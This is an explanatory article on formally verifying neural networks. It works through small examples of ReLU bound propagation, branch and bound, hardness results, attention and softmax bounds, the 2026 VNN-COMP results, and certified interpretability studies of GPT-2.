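When nobody can write a specification, researchers often have a person or another learned system judge whether each output is acceptable. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use such a judge in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* to calculate bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. Their judge is a function H that returns 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. H could be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators, and the calculation is the same for each.

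This makes "harmful" precise by defining it as "H returns 1", but H could be a poor test of harm. If H only checked for forbidden words, it would pass a politely written fraud. Nazeri and colleagues also require that if the start of a reply is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too, which makes harmlessness a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. A word list always meets this condition, but a thoughtful person's judgments might not, because a reply could quote a fraudulent letter and then explain how to recognise it.

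A specification can also use one network to judge another's output. In one competition problem, a network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network, trained alongside it, estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to be close to the request. A proof would establish that this holds for all inputs in a certain range, but the image might still be a blur for which the second network estimates ten metres.

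A result about a judge can still support a conclusion about real harm if someone knows how often the judge misses it. Since every harmful reply is either caught or missed,

Pr(harmful) ≤ Pr(H returns 1) + Pr(harmful, but H returns 0).

Suppose a proof limits the first term on the right to one in a million, but one reply in 10,000 is harmful and gets past the judge. The best limit on harmful replies is then about one in 10,000, and a tighter proof about H would hardly change it. To estimate the second term, somebody has to read replies that the judge passed and decide, without using H, which ones are harmful.

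## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Once engineers have written down a property such as local robustness or an output range, a verifier can settle it by finding one input that breaks it, or by calculating a limit on the output that holds for all the allowed inputs at once. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this is done. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

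h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 2.5.

### Three attempts at one proof

The method that takes the least computation uses intervals, as Astrée does for ordinary programs. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same holds for h₂, which gives y ≤ 4. This limit is correct but too high to prove the claim, because the method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately even though they share an input. For y to reach 4, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would both have to equal 2, and x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

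A better attempt keeps formulas in x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. ReLU is not a straight line, but between −2 and 2 it never rises above the line that joins its two end points:

ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1 for −2 ≤ z ≤ 2.

Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This time x₂ cancels, so the limit drops from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5.

The error comes from the straight line, which is 1 too high at z = 0. To remove it, the verifier can split the problem by the sign of x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ is exactly 0, and y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, and

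y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3.

That is no improvement, so the verifier splits this half again, by the sign of x₁ − x₂. The proof then has three cases:

| Case | Limit on y |
|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ ≤ 2 |

Every input falls under at least one case, so y never exceeds 2, and the claim holds. If the claim had been y ≤ 1.9, the last case would have led to a counterexample, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where y = 2.

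### Solving for a counterexample

ReLUs make verification hard. Without them, looking for a counterexample would be a linear program, which means finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that such problems take only polynomial time.

One way to include ReLUs is to treat each as a choice between two linear programs, but the number of programs can then double with every ReLU. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these choices by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear programs that starts from a wrong answer and repairs it step by step. It stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs them when it can. It splits into cases only after repairing the same ReLU several times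 (five in the paper's experiments).

On the small network, Reluplex would look for inputs with y ≥ 2.5. It might try h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5. But h₁ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, so x₁ − x₂ = 0 and h₂ should be 0. Correcting h₂ lowers y to 2, which is too low, and raising y violates one of the ReLUs again. No counterexample exists, so the repairs cannot succeed and Reluplex eventually has to split.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. They first compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, giving the other solvers four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, and no other solver solved more than three. They then proved, in about eight hours in total, that 42 of the networks never output that the way is clear in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another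 property took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, and Reluplex still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. Reluplex often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because the tighter limits then fixed all the rest.

One result pointed to a problem in the specification more than in the networks. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear" would never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. This behavior later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away.

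Mixed-integer programming hands the whole problem to a solver that allows some variables to take only whole-number values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that uses one on-off variable d for each ReLU. For a ReLU in the small network, with input z and output h, it is

z = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ 2(1 − d), 0 ≤ s ≤ 2d, where d is 0 or 1.

If d = 0, then s must be 0, so h = z and the ReLU is on. If d = 1, then h must be 0 and the ReLU is off. The 2s are limits on the size of z, which the verifier must be given beforehand.

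Solvers usually begin by letting d be a fraction. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and d = ¼ for both neurons, h₁ and h₂ can each be 1.5, so y = 3. This is the same limit as before, because adding the two inequalities h ≤ 2(1 − d) and h − z ≤ 2d gives h ≤ z/2 + 1. The solver then has to try d = 0 and d = 1 separately to lower the limit to 2. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

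### Bounds for a whole network

For larger networks, most verifiers calculate bounds directly instead of solving a program in every case. This is called bound propagation, and its simplest form uses intervals. If a layer computes Wx + b, the verifier finds the lower bound of each output by using the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the upper bound.

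Interval errors build up quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread a verifier across two processors and, to save memory, used intervals instead of the usual linear bounds for some hidden layers. This shifted the final limits by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 with six layers.

The linear version, CROWN, follows the second attempt above. For each ReLU, the verifier first finds a lower limit l and an upper limit u on its input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and the verifier replaces it with z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and the verifier replaces it with 0. Researchers call these ReLUs stable. An unstable ReLU can be on or off, and the verifier encloses it between two lines:

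αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is the z/2 + 1 used earlier. The verifier then works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear formula in the inputs, whose largest value is easy to find. In a deep network, the verifier must first apply the same procedure to the hidden layers, because each neuron's lines depend on its l and u.

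The slope α matters whenever a coefficient is negative. Suppose the output of the small network were h₁ − h₂. Then

h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂).

With α = 1 the limit is 3. With α = ½ the formula becomes x₂ + 1, so the limit is 2, which is exact because the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 produces it. α-CROWN treats the slopes of all the unstable ReLUs as adjustable numbers and improves them in small steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a correct limit, so the search can stop at any point. Adjusting α cannot lower the limit of 3 for the original claim, because both coefficients in y = h₁ + h₂ are positive and α never appears in the formula.

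No method that bounds each neuron separately can prove a bound tighter than 3 here, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both ReLUs receive 1, and each neuron's own constraints allow an output of 1.5. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and rewriting the network does not always avoid it. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that even the best neuron-by-neuron bounds are inexact for every finite ReLU network that returns the larger of two numbers.

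The remedy is to bound several neurons together. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced a general way to do this. In the small network, the two diagonals of the input square divide it into four triangles, and y is linear on each. If a linear formula is at least as large as y at the corners of every triangle, it is therefore at least as large everywhere. The formula x₁ + 1 passes this test. It equals y at all four corners of the square and exceeds y by 1 in the middle. So

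h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2,

which proves the claim without any splitting.

The computation needed to find the best joint bounds can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) uses overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. It verified up to 14 percent more images on ReLU networks than earlier methods. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) calculates joint bounds only for a few neurons whose separate bounds seem to lose the most precision. With this method, the verifier Marabou solved 49 percent more queries in 17 percent less time, but the paper tested it only on fully connected networks that read handwritten digits.

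### Branch and bound

The three-case proof is an example of branch and bound, the method behind most current complete verifiers. The verifier keeps a list of open cases. It takes one at a time and calculates a bound on the output. If the bound proves the property for that case, the verifier closes the case. If the verifier finds an actual counterexample, it reports it and stops. Otherwise, it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list. When the list is empty, the property is proved.

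With k unstable ReLUs, there are at most 2ᵏ cases in which every ReLU is fixed, and the network is linear in each of them. The procedure must finish if the verifier solves these cases exactly. Good bounds settle most cases long before every ReLU is fixed. The small network needed three cases instead of four because the limit was already low enough when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

The verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes. In the small network, the half with x₁ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 4/3. The other half needs one more split, at x₂ = 0, and each quarter gives y ≤ 2.5, which is just enough. Splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs per network. For a photograph with 3,072 inputs, halving every input's range once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

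After a split, the linear bounds need some way to use the new condition. Suppose a verifier is working on the case x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and needs an upper limit on 2x₁ + x₂. If it looks only at the ranges of the inputs, it gets 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1, but that point is not in this case. For any β ≥ 0, however,

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂),

because subtracting a multiple of something that is zero or negative cannot make the result smaller. With β = 1, the right side is x₁, so the limit is 1, the best possible. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that β-CROWN gives each split a multiplier of this kind and adjusts all of them together with the slopes α. The verifier can then avoid solving a separate linear program for each case, and graphics processors can bound thousands of cases at once.

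Cutting planes reduce the number of splits. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1, that removes some of the impossible behaviours an approximation allows without removing any counterexample. Verifiers can also derive cutting planes from cases they have already ruled out. If they have shown that no counterexample exists with neurons 3 and 7 both off, every remaining candidate satisfies d₃ + d₇ ≤ 1, where d₃ and d₇ are the on-off variables from mixed-integer programming. This inequality also excludes fractional answers such as d₃ = d₇ = ¾, so it can tighten the limits in other branches.

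A verifier can reuse closed cases in later proofs. To find the largest ε for which a network is robust around an image, engineers run almost the same check for many values of ε. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores the combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has ruled out. If it has ruled out a combination for ε = 0.1, it need not check it again for ε = 0.05, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Reusing these results made verification up to 1.9 times faster.

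In exact arithmetic all these methods are sound, but they are not all complete:

| Method | Result for the small network | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | y ≤ 4 | no |
| Linear bounds, even with the best slopes | y ≤ 3 | no |
| Joint bounds on groups of neurons | y ≤ 2 | not in general |
| Reluplex | claim proved | yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | y ≤ 2 | yes |
| Branch and bound on ReLUs | y ≤ 2 | yes |

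Real verifiers round their numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their program, which used rounded arithmetic for speed, could not guarantee soundness.

### A logical formula as a network

To show that exponential time is probably unavoidable for complete methods in the worst case, researchers turn a notoriously hard problem into a question about a network. The problem, called 3SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true, where the formula joins clauses of three terms each, such as

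(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

Sälzer and Lange represent true as 1 and false as 0, so "not A" becomes 1 − a. A clause with terms p, q and r becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up its clauses. For this formula, the sum is

g = 2 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1).

If A is true and the others are false, g = 2 and the formula holds. If A and B are true and C is false, g = 1, because the second clause fails.

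The difficulty is that a network also accepts fractions. With every input at ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a formula that no truth values satisfy. The network therefore needs a second kind of output, one for each input:

ReLU(½ − a) + ReLU(a − ½) − ½.

Each check is |a − ½| − ½, which is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. The verifier must decide whether g can equal the number of clauses while every check equals 0, which is possible exactly when the formula can be true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore give a fast way to solve every formula, and thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

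Katz and colleagues gave the first proof along these lines, but Sälzer and Lange found that its test for fractions failed because it accepted every number between 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that a verifier can confirm a counterexample quickly. The earlier version had not ruled out the possibility that every counterexample had impractically many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead give the verifier a list of which ReLUs are on, which reduces the check to a single linear program.

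Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. A counterexample can be demonstrated briefly, but proving that none exists may require going through an enormous number of cases, and no one knows a general way to shorten such a proof.

### What hardness means for a particular network

The result implies that no fast method works for all networks unless one also exists for 3SAT. Researchers have looked for restrictions that would make the problem easy, mostly without success. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks with very few neurons in each layer.

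A network with few inputs is somewhat easier to verify. With two inputs and 100 neurons in one hidden layer, the network divides the input space into at most 5,051 regions on which it is linear, and a computer can check them all. With five inputs, there can be about 79 million regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption about 3SAT, no method is essentially faster in the worst case than going through the regions.

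Verifying a network can be hard even when its weights are irregular, like those of a trained network, rather than fitted together exactly as in the formula above. Soltanalian (2026) proved this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* by adding random noise to every weight. The proof uses formulas for which either all the clauses can be true together or at least a tenth must always fail. In a network built from such a formula, the difference between the two cases grows with the number of clauses. Noise with a typical size of about 0.0005 almost never changes the verdict, so the noisy network is as hard to verify as the formula is to solve.

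This rules out a guarantee for every network with noisy weights. As Soltanalian says, it doesn't show that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and the ACAS Xu proofs show that some can be verified. The difficulty also depends on the property being proved. For the small network, intervals prove y ≤ 4.5, linear bounds prove y ≤ 3.5, and only y ≤ 2.5 needs splitting or joint bounds.

The difficulty also depends on the input region. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4, both ReLUs are always on, so y = 2x₁ and one calculation is enough. This is why local robustness with a small ε can be practical to verify even in a network with thousands of ReLUs. Most of them may be stable in that region, and only the unstable ones can require splitting. Training can increase the number of stable ReLUs. NP-completeness is therefore a good reason not to expect a verifier that always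 answers quickly, but a particular network may still be practical to verify.

### Why attention is harder

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into positive weights that add up to 1:

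weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The output is the average of the values with these weights.

In an ordinary layer, each product is a fixed weight times a variable. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the network multiplies two variables, q and k. Their product forms a saddle-shaped surface, and no finite number of splits makes it linear. Splitting the ranges of q and k into smaller ones tightens the bounds on the product, but if the property holds with no margin, the splitting may never end.

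A verifier can still enclose the product between planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + q)(1 − k) ≥ 0, and multiplying this out gives

qk ≤ 1 + q − k.

The inequality (1 − q)(1 + k) ≥ 0 gives another upper plane, qk ≤ 1 − q + k. Which plane is better depends on what the network computes next. For an upper limit on qk − q, the first plane gives 2, which is exact, and the second gives 4. For qk − k, the first gives 4 and the second gives the exact limit, 2.

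An established method for transformers always used the first plane. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, wanted to use the lower of the two planes at each point, which is more accurate but no longer linear. If U₁ and U₂ are the planes, the lower one is

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This turns the problem into one that verifiers can already handle. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line αz gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a weighted average of the two planes. The verifier can adjust α for each product, as α-CROWN does for each neuron.

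The comparison covered 1,400 tasks, using ten models that judge whether a review is positive. In each task, the numbers that represent one word could change by a limited amount. The two methods performed about equally on models with one layer, but with six layers the new method proved robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large. The version with adjusted slopes did worse on only one task, so the gain seems dependable, at least for small models of this kind.

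Softmax causes a different problem, because every weight depends on all the scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of it exactly. It finds the smallest possible weighted average of some fixed values when the verifier knows a range for each score. If all the other scores stay fixed, raising one score moves the average in only one direction, or not at all, so the minimum occurs with every score at the top or bottom of its range. For K scores that leaves 2ᴷ combinations, but most are unnecessary because the smallest values should get the highest scores. The verifier sorts the values from smallest to largest, sets the scores for the first m to the top of their ranges and the rest to the bottom, and tries every m from 0 to K.

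For example, let the values be 0, 1 and 5, and let each exp(s) lie between 1 and 3:

| Values with the highest score | Average |
|---|---|
| none | (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 |
| 0 | (0 + 1 + 5)/5 = 1.2 |
| 0 and 1 | (0 + 3 + 5)/7 ≈ 1.14 |
| all | (0 + 3 + 15)/9 = 2 |

The exact minimum is about 1.14. If the verifier bounded each weight separately, it would find that each is at least 1/7, and could prove only that the average is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

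Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested this on small attention models that classify handwritten digits. When the task was to tell 0 from 1 and each pixel could change by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 20 to 78 percent with a 16-token model. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. They also proved that no method that uses only the separate score ranges can give a better limit on this average, so further progress needs information the ranges leave out, such as which scores rise and fall together when the input changes.

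## How large a network can be verified, and can the verdict be trusted?

The best evidence of how well these methods scale comes from VNN-COMP, a verification competition held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the verifiers themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results for 13 verifiers and 3,373 questions in the main track.

### The 2026 competition

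Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which ranges from 20 seconds to many minutes. A verifier gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94 percent of the time. For each of the 24 problem sets, the organisers rescale the points so that the best tool gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

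| Verifier | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94 percent of the questions. That figure is a little flattering, because 1,080 of them concern networks with only about 4,000 parameters (the weights and constants that training sets). It settled all of those and 91 percent of the rest. Many questions were also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, looks for a counterexample with a standard attack and then tries bound propagation without any splitting, and it settled 46 percent. Developers could also choose settings to suit the problem sets, so an engineer with a new network should probably expect worse results.

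Vibecheck did surprisingly well, scoring within 3 percent of α,β-CROWN, which is the product of years of research at several universities. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known methods, including bound propagation and mixed-integer programming, with a version of branch and bound for graphics processors that its developers think may be new. Wehbe and Bak could draw on the published research behind α,β-CROWN, and Bak had already written a verifier called nnenum, though it finished eleventh.

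### Why parameter count misleads

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, which classifies photographs and has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved every property that the organisers set for this network. The tool did much worse on two vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, although they have only about 70,000 parameters each.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
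|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The size of network that can be verified depends heavily on how many inputs may change. The VGG-16 questions allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each neuron in the early layers of VGG-16 takes input from only a small patch of the image, so changing one pixel leaves most of those neurons' values unchanged. The verifier then has far fewer uncertain values to track than the size of the network suggests. The lattice networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can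 split the input region into small boxes.

It also matters how many ReLUs are unstable within the region. A problem set called Relusplitter shows this directly. It takes a network and produces another that computes the same function but is harder to verify. For example, suppose a ReLU receives a number z between 1 and 3. It is always on, so its output is z. One can replace it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

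which also equals z, but both of these ReLUs are unstable. The leading two verifiers settled all 120 Relusplitter questions, but PyRAT settled only 94.

The transformers are hard to verify partly because attention multiplies variables by each other. Their proposers had already made them easier by using only two or three layers. They had also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step once training ends.

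The comparison between the transformers and VGG-16 is not entirely fair, because the transformer set excludes questions that a simple bounding method could answer, and the VGG-16 set was not filtered this way. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 answers were counterexamples rather than proofs. These networks round their weights to +1 or −1 and use a function that jumps between those values, which is awkward for methods based on straight lines.

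Memory also limits how large a network can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores anything else. They split each weight table between two graphics processors and reassembled it only when the verifier needed it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. With branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each neuron, so splitting the weights helps less.

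*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests faster software for computing bounds on networks with up to 13.6 million neurons. Computing a bound for a network that large is easier than proving something useful about it, because the bound may be too loose.

### What researchers have certified about GPT-2

One problem set in the competition concerns text classification. A language model is used to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies. One of the network's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The verifiers check whether the network gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these questions and found counterexamples in 662. The proofs do not cover the language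 model or the rest of the step that turns sentences into numbers.

Two papers from September 2026 study the internals of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its small version has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Both papers start from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs.

The neurons in a language model are hard to interpret, so researchers often train a stand-in, a second network that imitates part of the model with a small number of active features. Each feature gets a readable label, such as a topic. Anyone who relies on the labels needs the stand-in to match the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure the match by the smallest δ for which they can prove

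‖g(h) − s(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in a region,

where g is the part of GPT-2, s is the stand-in, and h is a list of 768 numbers for each token. They build a single network that computes g(h) − s(h) and use an ordinary verifier to bound its output.

Ladner and Althoff proved a typical δ below 1 for one type of stand-in at layer 1. That is not very reassuring, because rephrasing a sentence can change GPT-2's own values at that point by about as much. The match was worse in later layers, and loose bounds are not the only reason, since attacks also found larger real mismatches there. Ladner and Althoff cut the proved limit for layer 6 by about 90 percent by retraining its stand-in with verification in mind. Even then, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that the feature would survive a change of wording.

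Each of these proofs covers one layer of GPT-2. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they construct a new region at each layer from the values that rephrased sentences produce there. None of the proofs follows a change in the text through the whole model or concerns the text that GPT-2 writes.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, study GPT-2's attention heads, the separate attention computations that run side by side in each layer. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether each head's largest weight would stay on the same token if every number that represents the text changed by up to ε:

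| ε | Proved for head 10 | Proved for head 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 0% | 0% |

This shows a difference between two heads that researchers had put in the same category. But the regions are tiny. According to the paper, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour, so each region probably contains no sentence except the original.

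Zhang and colleagues also report results for deeper layers and for all of GPT-2, but these are not proofs in the same sense. The method replaces a stack of layers with a linear approximation, estimates the approximation's error from samples, and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor, which is 2 for the whole model. They describe all their certified results as sound, but the largest possible error for the whole model could be more than double the largest error in the sample. They do have a provable limit on the error, but on a small artificial transformer it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. They searched 450 cases for a counterexample and found none, so the results for the whole model are good evidence but not proof.

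The computation is also slow, taking about 45 minutes per sample on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. The method certified 41 percent of cases on that model, while attacks failed to break 91 percent.

Researchers are trying to verify larger models. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues cite as work towards an abstract domain for large GPT models.

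### Texts of any length

Most verifiers for text work on a fixed number of tokens, and longer texts cost more. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, avoid this for state-space models, an alternative to transformers that summarises everything it has read in a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each token updates a number h by the rule

h′ = ah + u, with a between 0 and 1.

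Suppose a is at most 0.9 and u lies between −1 and 1. If h is between −10 and 10, the next value is too, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. That one calculation covers a text of any length. Astrée uses the same reasoning for loops in ordinary programs.

In this way they can prove that a model classifies a document correctly after a passage that repeats any number of times, even if each copy contains different small changes. Their models are small. When they allowed the preceding text to be any sequence of tokens from a given set, the proofs were informative mainly when the set contained only one token. The method also doesn't carry over directly to transformers, because attention uses every earlier token instead of a fixed-size summary.

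### Verifying a model from the outside

Many companies let people use a language model without giving them its weights, so an outsider can only send it texts and examine the replies. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such testing cannot lead to a proof for texts of even modest length.

With V possible tokens, there are Vⁿ texts of length n. Suppose a verifier has tried all of them except one, and every reply was acceptable. A model that fails only on the remaining text would have given the same replies, so a sound verifier cannot yet report the property as proved. In the worst case it has to try every text. For texts of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁴⁷ texts.

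Dijkstra made the same argument about the multiplier, and it is just as strong here. Queries alone cannot provide certainty, but people who have the weights can still attempt a proof, and outsiders can estimate how often a model fails.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is practical only for sets of inputs with a compact description, such as a simple grammar. Verification also requires some knowledge of how the model works, because a compact description can be as broad as "all texts of up to ten tokens."

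Their proposal is to replace the model with a weighted automaton, a much simpler device that keeps a row of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table for each token it reads:

f(w₁w₂…wₙ) = λ · M(w₁) · M(w₂) ⋯ M(wₙ) · μ.

Here λ is the starting row, M(w) is the table for token w, and μ turns the final row into a single number, such as the probability of the text. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing automata and for combining them with rules about which texts are allowed.

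The conversion first rewrites attention, which computes a weighted average, so that the average updates as each token arrives. If the tokens so far have a total weight of 3 and an average value of 2, a new token with weight 1 and value 6 raises the average to (3 × 2 + 1 × 6)/4 = 3. The conversion then runs the model on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some length, records the results in a large table, and uses a standard matrix method to extract an automaton that approximately reproduces them.

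The large table brings back the exponential growth the method was supposed to avoid. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The construction also covers only one attention layer. Since the weights depend on the last token, that token must be fixed before the running calculation starts, so each possible last token needs its own calculation.

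Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of an automaton. A model can pass despite small differences, which could include a rare harmful reply. The paper draws an interesting connection between two fields, but nobody could yet use it to verify a working language model.

### When "proved" is wrong

Even a verifier based on a sound method can report a false property as proved, because verifiers are programs and programs have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted these errors in the main track:

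| Verifier | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 |

Not all of these errors are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT and nnenum made most of their errors on the sentence-classification problems, 86 and 54 respectively.

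The table probably misses some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answers. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers run the network on the counterexample one of them supplied. If the network's output violates the property, the other verifier's proof was wrong. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns 10 points.

The verifier SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound. Yet 204 of them counted as correct in the competition, and the tool made only two errors in the whole track. A good competition record is therefore weak evidence that a verifier's method is sound.

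The vision transformers raise a similar doubt. ACT reported all 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no other tool more than 111. The problem set's proposers had removed most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's answers could all be true, since strong attacks had failed on the same images. But ACT made ten errors on two other problem sets, so its result needs further checks before it is treated as a breakthrough. The result also accounts for about 38 of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum score.

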